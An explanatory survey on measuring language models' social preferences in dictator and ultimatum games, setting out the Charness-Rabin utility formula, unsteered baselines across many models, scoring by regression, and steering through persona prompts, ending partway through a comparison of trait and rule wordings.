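# Steering language models toward stated social preferences in economic games

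## The dictator game and four ways of valuing another player's payoff

Economic games are small decisions about money, made under fixed rules, that economists use to measure how people weigh their own gain against someone else's. For decades the players were people, mostly students. In the last few years researchers have also given these games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some researchers want cheap stand-ins for human subjects. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that economists can pilot an experiment on models before they pay anyone to take part. Others, such as Leng and Yuan (2023) in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, want to know how a model treats other parties before anyone lets it allocate resources on its own.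 Both uses raise the question of whether a researcher can set how a model trades its own payoff against another player's, and whether that setting holds.

### Why giving counts as concern for others

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second player, who starts with nothing and makes no decision. The dictator has no monetary reason to give, as Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) explain in their review *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, so anyone who cares only about money keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, so a generous offer may just be a way to avoid rejection. When strangers play the dictator game once, the second player cannot retaliate or return the favour, so economists read giving as concern for the other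 person.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, summarised more than a hundred experiments published over 25 years, in which the average dictator gave away about 28% of the money. Individual choices cluster at nothing and at half, so a model that gave 28% every time would match the human mean but behave like hardly any human.

Giving in the dictator game probably reveals less concern for the other player than it seems to. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one re-analysis of Engel's data, by Zhang and Ortmann in 2014. They found his results robust, with the important exception that letting the dictator take money from the other player has a significant effect, where Engel had reported none. Capraro and colleagues describe one of the experiments behind that dispute, run by the economist John List. His dictators had $10, the recipients had $5, and a dictator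 could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When List added the option of taking $1 from the recipient, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20% took the dollar.

Giving $2.50 had the same consequences in both versions, so if those dictators had put a fixed value on the other person's money, the extra option should not have moved anyone from giving $2.50 to giving nothing. Other dictators described in the same review paid $1 to avoid playing. In a related game, people chose the larger but unequally split total more often when the experimenters labelled it "more generous". Some of what looks like concern for the other player is evidently a response to what the situation seems to call for. This matters more with a language model, which has only the wording to go on.

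### One formula for four preferences

Splitting a fixed sum has another drawback. Whatever the dictator does, the total stays the same, so the game cannot detect a player who wants the total to be large. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, got around this by letting Player B choose between two complete allocations, each with a payoff for B and a payoff for a passive Player A. They ran the games for real money in Barcelona and Berkeley in 1998 and 1999, and they described B's preferences with one formula. Without its term for reciprocity it reads:

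U_B = (ρr + σs)π_A + (1 − ρr − σs)π_B

Here π_A and π_B are the two players' payoffs, and U_B is B's utility, a score for each allocation. B chooses the allocation with the higher score. When B is ahead of A, r is 1 and s is 0, and these values are reversed when B is behind. The weight B puts on A's payoff is ρ (rho) when B is ahead and σ (sigma) when B is behind, and the weight on B's own payoff is one minus that weight. If the two payoffs are equal, the score equals that payoff.

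The missing term lowers the weight on A after A has behaved badly. In a dictator game A has done nothing, so the term drops out, but in other games it matters a lot. Among the Barcelona players, 48% gave up 25 so that A would get 750 instead of 400. When A had first turned down an even 550 each, the share fell to 7%. This is a good reason to measure preferences over payoffs in dictator games before trying anything more elaborate.

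In the game that Charness and Rabin label Barc8, B chooses either 300 for A and 600 for B, or 700 for A and 500 for B. If ρ is 0.4 and σ is 0.1, the first allocation, where B is ahead, scores 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 600 = 480. The second, where B is behind, scores 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 500 = 520. B therefore gives up 100 so that A can gain 400. If B put no weight on A's payoff, B would choose the first allocation for the extra 100. Two-thirds of the 36 human players made that choice.

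Each of the four preferences corresponds to a set of values for ρ and σ. Under self-interest, ρ = σ = 0. Under competitiveness, σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0, B likes money and dislikes A having it, and the dislike is at least as strong when B is behind as when B is ahead. Under difference aversion, σ ≤ 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1, B values A's payoff when ahead and resents it when behind, so B favours equality in both cases. Under social welfare, 1 ≥ ρ ≥ σ ≥ 0, B wants more for both players, with extra concern for whoever has less.

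The ranges must include their end points because Charness and Rabin count self-interest as a special case of the other three preferences. They make an exception when both options pay B the same amount. In that case, a social-welfare player, for example, must choose the option that is better for A.

### What the human choices fit

Seven of the 29 games in the study were two-person dictator games, and they produced 232 choices. This section lists all seven because studies of language models reuse several of them. Payoffs are in the order A, B.

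| Game | Players | First option | Second option | Chose second | Preferences the second option fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 48 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 48% | Social welfare |
| Berk17 | 32 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 50% | Social welfare |
| Berk29 | 26 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 69% | Social welfare, self-interest |
| Barc8 | 36 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 33% | Social welfare, difference aversion |
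| Berk15 | 22 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 73% | Social welfare, difference aversion |
| Berk26 | 32 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 22% | Social welfare, difference aversion |
| Berk23 | 36 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 0% | Competitiveness, difference aversion |

The first option fits all four preferences in every game except Berk29, where it fits all but social welfare.

Charness and Rabin found 68% of the choices consistent with self-interest, 60% with competitiveness, 75% with difference aversion and 97% with social welfare. A choice is consistent with a preference if some ρ and σ in that preference's range would produce it, and these values may differ from person to person and from game to game. The percentages add up to 300% because one choice can be consistent with several preferences, so they are not shares of the population.

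In Barc8, a difference-averse B with ρ at 0.4 and σ at −0.2 scores keeping the money at 480 and giving it up at 460, so B keeps it. With ρ at 0.6 and σ at −0.1, the scores become 420 and 480, so B gives it up. Difference aversion therefore fits either choice in this game. The social-welfare range is even looser. Both options fit it in five of the seven games, which account for 170 of the 232 choices. The only choices it doesn't fit are those of the eight people in Berk29 who left A with 400 when giving A 750 would have cost them nothing.

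A player who flips a coin in every game provides a useful baseline. From the counts above, we can calculate how often, on average, this player's choices would match each preference.

| Preference | Range | Human choices consistent | Coin-flipper consistent | Human choices consistent, where only one option fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | ρ = σ = 0 | 68% | 56% | 64% |
| Competitiveness | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 | 60% | 58% | 53% |
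| Difference aversion | σ ≤ 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | 75% | 77% | 46% |
| Social welfare | 1 ≥ ρ ≥ σ ≥ 0 | 97% | 87% | 87% |

So difference aversion, at 75%, fits slightly fewer choices than it would if players had flipped a coin, and most of the 97% for social welfare is due to the width of its range. Charness and Rabin address this problem in the last column, which keeps only the choices where a preference permits one option and rules out the other. Social welfare is still well ahead, at 87%, but that figure is based on just 62 choices. Of those, 36 come from Berk23, where the alternative gave everyone nothing and every preference permits the sensible choice.

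Barc2 and Berk17 are better evidence. There, 39 of 80 people paid 25 to put someone else 375 ahead of them, which none of the other three preferences can explain. Where B's own money was not at stake, Charness and Rabin attributed roughly 70% of choices to social welfare, 20% to difference aversion and 10% to competitiveness. These figures are about the closest the study comes to estimating how common each preference is in a population.

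They also fitted a single pair of values to all 903 choices by Player B, including those in games where A moved first. The estimates were about 0.42 for ρ and about −0.01 for σ, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On average, people put substantial weight on the payoff of someone who has less than they do and almost none on the payoff of someone who has more, which is the border between difference aversion and social welfare. The exact numbers depend on which games Charness and Rabin ran, as they acknowledge, and because people differ, the average may describe few of them.

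### One-goal personas are more extreme than people

Researchers who steer models seldom specify values for ρ and σ. They usually state a single goal, as Horton and colleagues do with personas that begin "You only care about". When Leng and Yuan analyse choices, they likewise reduce each preference to one rule: choose the option with the larger payoff for oneself, the larger lead over the other player, the smaller gap or the larger total. These rules are easy to state and score, but they correspond to values of ρ and σ that are unusual among people.

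Self-interest carries over exactly, and "maximise the total" is the point ρ = σ = ½, where the formula becomes half the sum of the two payoffs. This point lies inside the social-welfare range but lacks the extra concern for the worse-off player that Charness and Rabin included in "social welfare". In two of their games, Barc8 and Berk15, B can give up 100 so that A gains 400, which raises the total from 900 to 1,200. A total-maximiser would treat the games as identical, but 33% of people made the sacrifice in Barc8, where it put them behind A, and 73% made it in Berk15, where it left the two players level.

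"Minimise the gap" is harder to express in the formula because B's own payoff always counts. When B is ahead, the formula rearranges to π_B − ρ(π_B − π_A), which is B's own payoff minus ρ times the gap. When B is behind, it is B's own payoff plus σ times the gap, and σ is negative if B is difference-averse. For only the gap to count, ρ would have to grow without limit and σ would have to fall without limit, but Charness and Rabin cap ρ at 1.

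Suppose B must choose between two allocations: 200 for A and 800 for B, or nothing for both. A player who cares only about minimising the gap would choose nothing for both. No player in the difference-averse range would, because even at ρ = 1 the first allocation scores 200 and the second scores zero. Berk23 swaps the payoffs, so that A gets 800 and B gets 200. The difference-averse range then allows B to choose nothing for both if σ is below −⅓, but none of the 36 players did. "Get as far ahead as possible" is also a limiting case, at the far end of the competitive range, which has no lower bound.

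One-goal personas can still be useful, but a model that follows one perfectly should behave unlike people. Steering has worked if the model follows the rule the researcher stated, whereas comparing its choices with the human shares shows whether it resembles human subjects. These two tests are easy to confuse.

### Putting a model in the game

A researcher presents the game to a model in a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt often opens with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions where the researcher can tell the model that it is Player B. The researcher then describes the two allocations in a message and asks the model to choose one, and a script records the answer.

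The same prompt can produce different answers because, at each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, while at one it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Because answers vary, researchers repeat the question. Horton and colleagues ran each game 100 times per persona at temperature 1. Each run starts with no memory of the others, so if 70 of the 100 end in the first option, that share estimates how often this model picks that option under this prompt. It is not evidence of a population in which 70% hold one view and 30% another.

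The payoffs are also hypothetical. Leng and Yuan state them in game points, which a model can't spend. Charness and Rabin paid their players, and report in a footnote that Barcelona students who answered hypothetical versions in a survey sometimes looked more difference-averse than the paid players. So if an unsteered model looks more egalitarian than the people in the table above, hypothetical payoffs are one possible explanation. People answering the same questions unpaid would be a fairer comparison.

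The baseline is the model's choices without steering. Researchers can shift these choices in three ways. The easiest is a persona prompt, in which the researcher tells the model what kind of person it is or what it cares about. Researchers with access to the model's internals can instead change its activations, the numbers inside the model at a given layer (one stage of its computation) while it processes text. They usually do this by adding a steering vector, a direction in the space of those numbers that shifts the output. The third way is to train the model on examples or rewards, which changes its stored parameters, so the effect persists without the instruction.

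## Choosing payoffs and measuring the model before steering

### What a fixed sum can reveal

In the simplest dictator experiment, the player receives $100 and decides how much to give away. The amount is easy to record and compare with human results, but it is weak evidence of which of the four preferences produced it, and Charness and Rabin's formula shows why.

Suppose the dictator gives x out of 100 and keeps 100 − x. While x is below 50 the dictator is ahead, so the weight on the other player's payoff is ρ and the score is:

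ρx + (1 − ρ)(100 − x) = 100(1 − ρ) + (2ρ − 1)x

While the dictator is ahead, each extra dollar given changes the score by 2ρ − 1. This is positive only if ρ exceeds ½, meaning a dollar for the other player counts for more than a dollar for the dictator. Beyond 50 the dictator is behind, so σ replaces ρ and each extra dollar changes the score by 2σ − 1. If σ is below ½, giving more lowers the score, and the dictator stops at equality.

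Apart from ties at exactly ½, the formula therefore allows three answers: give nothing, give half or give everything.

| Preference | Gives nothing | Gives half | Gives everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Always | Never | Never |
| Competitiveness | Always | Never | Never |
| Difference aversion | If ρ is below ½ | If ρ is above ½ | Never |
| Social welfare | If ρ is below ½ | If ρ is above ½ and σ below ½ | If σ is above ½ |

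A dictator who keeps everything could hold any of the four preferences. An equal split rules out self-interest and competitiveness, but a difference-averse player (ρ = 0.6, σ = −0.2) and a social-welfare player (ρ = 0.6, σ = 0.2) both choose it. Some definitions obscure this overlap. Capraro and colleagues, for instance, define inequity aversion with ρ above ½, so every inequity-averse dictator splits equally.

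In Berk26, one of the seven games in the table of human choices above, the dictator divides a fixed sum, either keeping all 800 or giving away 400. Seven of 32 people split it, so by the formula only those seven had ρ above ½. A player with Charness and Rabin's average value of 0.42 would have kept all 800. Fixed weights do not explain well why some people give something but less than half.

A player who only wants a larger total, with ρ = σ = ½, scores every split of $100 at 50. If a researcher gives a model this preference and asks it to divide $100, every split fits the instruction equally well, so something other than the instruction determines which one the model chooses.

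The same weight on payoffs can describe different preferences in different formulas, which has already caused confusion. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave six economic games to the flagship chatbots of five companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 50 answers per game from each. In the dictator game, most of the chatbots usually gave $50 of the $100. The researchers then looked for the weight b on a player's own payoff, with 1 − b on the partner's, that best fitted behaviour across all six games. It was 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.6 for people, and they concluded that chatbots put more emphasis on fairness. But by their definition, a player with b = 0.5 maximises the combined payoff, and in the dictator game would be just as happy to keep the full $100 as to split it. They also fitted a version that takes square roots of the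 payoffs. In that version, b = 0.5 does favour an even split, because the first dollars a player receives count for more than the last.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers interpret such transfers as altruism, obedience to a fairness norm, or concern for one's self-image.

### Letting the total vary

The two players with ρ = 0.6 can be separated by a choice in which the dictator increases the total payoff by falling behind. In Barc2, for example, the dictator can choose 400 for each player, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player. The equal option scores 400 for both types of player. The social-welfare player (σ = 0.2) scores the unequal option at 450 and takes it, while the difference-averse player (σ = −0.2) scores it at 300 and chooses 400 each.

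Leng and Yuan built a set of such choices. The model picks between two options, B1 and B2, each of which states a payoff for the model and a payoff for its partner. Every payoff is 0, 200, 400 or 600 game points. Four values for each of the two players make 16 allocations, and pairing each allocation with each of the 15 others makes 16 × 15 = 240 settings. Each pair appears in both orders, which is useful because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Leng and Yuan ran each setting five times at a temperature of 0.2, for 1,200 answers per model.

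*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on steering that Leng co-wrote, reuses the same 240 settings and the same five samples but wrongly calls the game "zero-sum". In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, but this grid includes a choice between 600 for each player and nothing for either. Only 28 of the 240 settings offer the same total under both options. If the game were zero-sum, the two totals would never differ, so nobody could use it to measure social welfare.

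A weakness of the grid is that in 168 of its 240 settings, one option is at least as good as the other for both players, so a model can pick it without trading one player's payoff against the other's. These settings can still reveal competitive or difference-averse preferences, which sometimes lead a player to reject the better option, but they are easy for any sensible model. Only 22 settings require the model to give up some of its own payoff to make the total larger. With five runs each, 110 of the 1,200 answers directly test whether the model will make that sacrifice. A researcher who mainly cares about that question should run those 22 settings more often.

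### Three choices that tell the rules apart

The one-goal rules that researchers usually give models are easier to compare on a few settings than on the whole grid. The three choices below come from the grid. Payoffs are listed as (self, other), the reverse of the order in Charness and Rabin's games.

| Choice | Self-interest | Competitiveness | Difference aversion | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
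| (400, 200) or (200, 600) | First: 400 beats 200 | First: 200 ahead beats 400 behind | First: gap of 200 beats 400 | Second: total of 800 beats 600 |
| (200, 600) or (0, 0) | First: 200 beats 0 | Second: level beats 400 behind | Second: gap of 0 beats 400 | First: total of 800 beats 0 |
| (600, 0) or (400, 400) | First: 600 beats 400 | First: 600 ahead beats level | Second: gap of 0 beats 600 | Second: total of 800 beats 600 |

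Reading down the columns shows that each type of player makes a different sequence of choices. A self-interested player chooses first, first, first. A competitive player chooses first, second, first. A difference-averse player chooses first, second, second, and a player who maximises the total chooses second, first, second.

The choice between (200, 600) and (0, 0) has the same structure as the one in Berk23, where no human player destroyed everyone's money. A purely competitive or purely difference-averse player would have to choose (0, 0).

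The bottom two rows are enough to separate the four rules, but the top row is needed to distinguish an average player from a total-maximiser. Someone with the average human weights, ρ = 0.42 and σ = −0.01, takes the first option in the top row because they score (400, 200) at 316 and (200, 600) at 196. They then choose (200, 600) over (0, 0), and (400, 400) over (600, 0), by 400 to 348. This sequence of first, first, second matches none of the four rules. It shows that the player will share when ahead but won't give up some of their own payoff if doing so leaves them behind.

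Three answers are still too few to classify a model. Four of the eight possible sequences match a rule, so a model answering at random has a 50% chance of appearing to follow one. A researcher would at least need to repeat the choices, swap the order of the options, and check that the answers hold when the payoffs change.

### Turning 1,200 answers into four scores

Leng and Yuan score the whole grid at once. They record each answer as a number a, which is +1 if the model chose B1, −1 if it chose B2 and 0 in the rare case where it chose neither. For each setting they also work out which option each of the four one-goal rules favours, again writing +1 for B1, −1 for B2 and 0 for a tie. For the choice between (600, 0) and (400, 400), the values for self-interest, competitiveness (which they call competition), difference aversion and social welfare are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Leng and Yuan then fit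 a linear regression, a standard method for finding the weights that best predict one quantity from several others:

a = β₀ + β_I × self-interest + β_C × competition + β_D × difference aversion + β_W × social welfare + error

The four weights after β₀ are the model's scores. A player who always followed one rule would score 1 on it and 0 on the other three, provided its answers to tied settings showed no pattern of their own. Because the answers run from −1 to +1, each score can also be read as a difference in probability. If β_D is 0.4, the model is 40 percentage points more likely to choose an option when difference aversion favours that option than when it favours the other, with the other three rules unchanged. β₀ measures any general tendency to choose the first option.

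Counting how often the model's choices agree with each rule would be simpler than regression but misleading, because some rules often favour the same option. Self-interest and competition both favour an option in 164 of the 240 settings, and in 142 of those they favour the same one. A purely self-interested model would therefore look strongly competitive. Self-interest and social welfare overlap in the same way. The regression accounts for this overlap by crediting each rule only with what the other rules cannot explain. Difference aversion is the easiest of the four rules to isolate because it is uncorrelated with the others on this grid.

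These scores record the direction of each comparison but not its size, which is a problem for recovering ρ and σ from them. For example, the four rules give +1, +1, −1 and −1 both for a choice between (600, 0) and (400, 600) and for a choice between (600, 0) and (200, 600), so the regression must predict the same answer for both. But giving the partner 600 costs the model 200 in the first case and 400 in the second. A player with the average human weights would give up the 200 but not the 400. The regression can therefore make a player with consistent preferences look inconsistent.

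A low score is also ambiguous because random answering can produce it. A self-interest score of 0.6 could come from a model that gives some weight to its partner, or from one that follows self-interest but answers at random 40% of the time. To separate these cases, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use one set of parameters for what a model prefers and another for how it turns preferences into choices, and estimate both from its answers. A cruder check is to compare the five answers to each setting in the grid. Random answering makes them disagree, while a stable trade-off should leave most of them identical.

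### What models do without steering

Leng and Yuan measured baselines for eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, four LLaMA models from Meta and two models from Mistral AI. Most had a self-interest score below 1 and a moderate social welfare score, though the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 was an exception on social welfare. Competition scores were close to zero for most models. The largest LLaMA 2 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B scored about 0.4 to 0.5 on difference aversion, but the other models gave more weight to their own payoff or the total payoff than to equality.

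More capable GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested and put more weight on social welfare, while more capable LLaMA models were more self-interested. Leng and Yuan suspect that differences in how the companies trained their models explain this. They may well be right, but with two to four models per family, it is hard to tell whether these patterns are trends or chance.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 had little effect. Instructing the models to reason step by step had a larger one, making GPT-4 and Mixtral more generous but the largest LLaMA 3 more self-interested. Telling a model that its partner came from the same group, such as the same home town or school, raised the social-welfare score by 0.19 for GPT-4 and by 0.40 for the largest LLaMA 3. The baseline therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a researcher who describes the partner differently in the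 steered and unsteered runs can't attribute the difference in behavior to steering alone.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested newer models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They ran ten models between February 2025 and January 2026, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees (very roughly $0.25 to $2,400). Each figure below is the average percentage a model gave away as dictator, in most cases over 300 answers.

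| Model, as Polachek and colleagues name it | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 47.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 13.1 | 16.8 |
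| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25.4 | 47.0 | 30.9 | 44.8 | 24.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |

The models differed widely in how much they gave away. DeepSeek-R1 kept practically everything at every stake, GPT-4 gave away almost exactly half, and two Anthropic models were near opposite ends of the range. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 200 rupees in all 300 answers and exactly a fifth of 2,000 rupees in all 300. No fixed pair of weights in the formula can produce both results, because ρ would have to be above ½ for the smaller sum and around ½ for the larger one.

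The prompt makes these numbers awkward to use as baselines. Polachek and colleagues adapted it from a 2011 field experiment in India that was designed to provoke low offers. It advises the dictator outright that giving the other player as little as possible earns the most, and it tells the model to answer as if it were human. A model that gives nothing may just be following the advice. The table is better read as evidence of how models respond to a nudge towards self-interest, which makes GPT-4's consistently giving half more impressive than it looks.

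Two of the model names are doubtful too. Polachek and colleagues list the identifiers they sent to each company's servers. The identifier for "GPT-5.1" belongs to GPT-5, from August 2025, and the one for "Opus 4.1" belongs to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Anyone comparing these rows with other results should probably use the identifiers.

The same ten models also played the ultimatum game, where the partner can reject the offer. Five of them gave more as dictators than they offered when rejection was possible, which makes no sense for a player who wants money. GPT-4 gave about half as dictator and offered between 17% and 32% in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure of strategic reasoning. (The heading in their summary table is reversed, so "Yes" marks the models that gave less as dictators.) But their ultimatum prompt argues for low offers at much greater length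 than their dictator prompt, so a model that went along with the text would produce the same pattern. The wording also affected the offers in another way. The ultimatum prompt opened by asking for a human response, and when the researchers repeated that request near the end, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by an estimated 30% of the sum while Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 7%.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, kept their ultimatum prompts short to avoid this sort of influence. Across sums from $10 to $10,000, the average offer ranged from 7.5% of the total for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 (23.2%), a compact version of DeepSeek-R1 (33.1%), Llama 3.3 (44.1%) and Mistral 7B (62.3%) fell in between. A selfish player may offer something for fear of rejection, but that can hardly explain an offer of two-thirds. Araujo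 and Uhlig think that training models to be polite and helpful may have gone too far.

The offers behind their averages depend strongly on whom the model plays for. At the smallest stake, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but suggested about 20% when a human asked it for advice in an otherwise identical game. Neither number is more the model's "real" preference than the other, so the relevant baseline for a steering experiment is the one measured in the same role as the steered runs.

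### Where the baselines disagree

Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved in opposite ways in two of these studies, so either one alone would give a misleading picture of the model. When Xie and colleagues had it make ultimatum offers, it offered the partner $90 to $99 out of $100 in a large fraction of its answers. Polachek and colleagues recorded an average offer of 2%. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but the advice in the Polachek prompt seems a likelier cause of the difference than a small update.

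Researchers also disagree about whether the size of the sum matters. Leng and Yuan varied the stated value of 100 points from $0.01 to $10,000 and found hardly any change in their models' scores. Araujo and Uhlig found that offers fell as the sum grew for four of their six models. Llama 3.2's offers fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Gemma's offers rose, and GPT-5 mini's did not change. Part of the explanation may be that Leng and Yuan changed only the exchange rate, so their models still chose between the same small numbers, while Araujo and Uhlig increased the number the model had to divide. If so, models are reacting more to the numbers in the prompt than to the value of the money, and a researcher should keep those numbers constant between baseline and steered runs.

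The evidence is consistent on a few points. Strong competitiveness is rare in Leng and Yuan's scores, and it can't be distinguished from self-interest in the fixed-sum studies. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose close to an even split in dictator games with quite different prompts. Beyond that, it is safest to assume that an untested model could have almost any social preferences before steering. Even results from a closely related model are a poor guide. For example, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% in one ultimatum experiment, while the model labelled GPT-5.1 offered 45% in the other.

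### Why a steering effect needs its baseline

Suppose a researcher tells a model to be fair and it then gives away half. That would be a change of 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 under the Polachek prompt, but only about one point for GPT-4, so the instruction might have had no effect on GPT-4. When the goal is self-interest, a model that already keeps everything cannot keep more, so a lack of change doesn't show whether the steering works. The researcher then needs payoffs under which the unsteered model doesn't already keep everything.

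In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), the unsteered model gave $15 on average, and steering it towards altruism raised that to as much as $55, more than half of what it had. A model that started near an equal split, as GPT-4 did under the Polachek prompt, could reach the same share after a far smaller change. The final amount alone is therefore a poor measure of a steering method's strength. Giving $55 also reflects something other than difference aversion, because a player who wanted a smaller gap would have stopped at half.

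On the grid, the effect of steering is the steered score minus the baseline score, and a researcher should report it for all four rules. Suppose an instruction to be fair raises difference aversion by 0.3. If social welfare falls by 0.3, the instruction has replaced one kind of concern for the partner with another. If self-interest falls instead, the model has become more willing to give up some of its own payoff for equality. The difference-aversion score alone would show the same success in both cases.

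The baseline has to use the same settings, option order, temperature and wording as the steered runs, apart from the steering. For example, if Sonnet 4.5 were measured without steering at 200 rupees and then steered at 2,000, it would appear to have become 30 percentage points more selfish even if the steering had no effect.

Repeating one prompt hundreds of times does not protect against this, since the 300 answers at each stake were unanimous. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) argue that many dictator-game studies overlook the system prompt and the effect of slight changes in wording. They propose testing several system prompts and several neutral rewordings of the game. In a steering experiment, this would measure how much the baseline varies as well as its average. If neutral rewordings alone move the unsteered model by 20 percentage points, a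 persona that moves it by 15 could be having no more effect than any other change of wording.

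## Steering by prompt

Persona prompts differ in how much they specify about payoffs, and therefore in how much the model has to infer. A trait prompt names a quality ("you are a competitive person") without stating what such a person would choose. A rule prompt states what to maximise or minimise, such as the total payoff. A profile prompt describes a person through a biography, demographic facts or personality scores, without mentioning how that person values payoffs.

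### Personas that state a goal

Horton and colleagues tested personas on Charness and Rabin's dictator games. Horton released a first version alone in January 2023, and the revision of February 2026 repeats the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. It uses three personas:

- Inequity-averse: "You only care about fairness between players"
- Efficient: "You only care about the total payoff of both players"
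- Self-interested: "You only care about your own payoff"

There is no competitive persona. Each model played each of six games 100 times per persona at temperature 1. The games are the dictator games listed earlier, except Berk17, which has the same payoffs as Barc2. The table shows which option each persona calls for if "fairness" means a smaller gap, as Horton and colleagues assume. The model plays as B, and payoffs are in the order A, B.

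| Game | First option | Second option | Fairness | Total payoff | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | First | Second | First |
| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | Second | Second | First |
| Berk15 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | Second | Second | First |
| Berk23 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | Second | First | First |
| Berk26 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | Second | Tie | First |
| Berk29 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | First | Second | Tie |

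The models followed their personas with few exceptions. Without a persona, Llama-3-70B tended to favor its own payoff, and the other three tended to favor the larger total payoff. For those three, the efficient persona mostly matched their default choices, so how closely they followed the other two personas is better evidence that the prompt changed their choices.

In two of the games, a persona's instruction doesn't settle the choice. Both options in Berk26 total 800, so they tie for the efficient persona, and Berk29 pays the self-interested persona 400 either way. Horton and colleagues describe Berk26 as the only such game. In Berk26, GPT-4o with the efficient persona always chose 400 each over keeping all 800, though its instruction gave it no reason to. Some other tendency, perhaps a liking for even splits, determined the choice. A persona that seems to control the model completely may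 only be outweighing the model's other tendencies in games where the instruction favors one option.

Earlier models were worse at following personas. In the 2023 version, Horton ran four models of the GPT-3 family, and only the most capable one, text-davinci-003, changed its choices with the persona. The other three typically picked the same option whatever he told them. He also checked whether text-davinci-003 could recall the published human results. Its estimate was that 43% of people chose the first option in Berk23, when the true figure is 100%. Even accurate recall would not explain why the model followed personas, because it made opposite choices under different ones.

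Anyone who repeats the experiment should take the payoffs from Charness and Rabin rather than from the example printed in the paper. The example offers either 400 for A and 600 for B, or 700 for A and 300 for B. It is not one of the original dictator games, and both options total 1,000, so the efficient persona would have no basis for choosing between them.

### When equality means nothing for anyone

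DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B failed to follow the fairness persona in Berk23, where the only way to close the gap between the players' payoffs is to leave both with nothing, which destroys 1,000. In the other games, choosing the smaller gap never costs both players money. Horton and colleagues don't name GPT-4o or Claude among the failures, so those two apparently chose to leave both players with nothing.

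Whether the model is to blame for this failure is debatable. None of Charness and Rabin's players chose the option that left everyone with nothing either, and many people would deny that it is fair. This persona also states a value that the model has to interpret as "minimise the gap", whereas the other two specify a quantity that anyone can calculate.

DeepSeek and Llama may have interpreted "fairness" in its everyday sense, or they may have interpreted it as equality and still avoided the waste, despite the word "only". A researcher could distinguish these explanations by rerunning Berk23 with a persona told to care only about minimizing the payoff gap. If the models then choose the zero payoffs, the word "fairness" explains why they didn't before.

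### Naming the trait or stating the rule

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of wording on Leng and Yuan's 240-setting grid, using Llama3 8B, a much smaller version of Llama-3-70B. Their paper is about steering through activations, and they included the prompts as reference points. The trait prompt begins "Imagine that you are" and the rule prompt begins "Imagine that you prioritize". Each score in the table is the regression weight for the preference that the prompt targets, where 1 means perfect adherence.

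| Preference | Trait prompt | Rule prompt | Unsteered | Trait | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | "a competitive person" | "maximizing your relative advantage over the other player" | 0.256 | 0.578 | 0.674 |
| Difference aversion | "an equality-minded person" | "minimizing the payoff gap between players" | 0.085 | 0.522 | 0.798 |
| Self-interest | "a self-interested person" | "maximizing your own payoff" | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.680 |
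| Social welfare | "a social-welfare-oriented person" | "maximizing the total payoff for everyone" | 0.086 | 0.468 | 0.781 |

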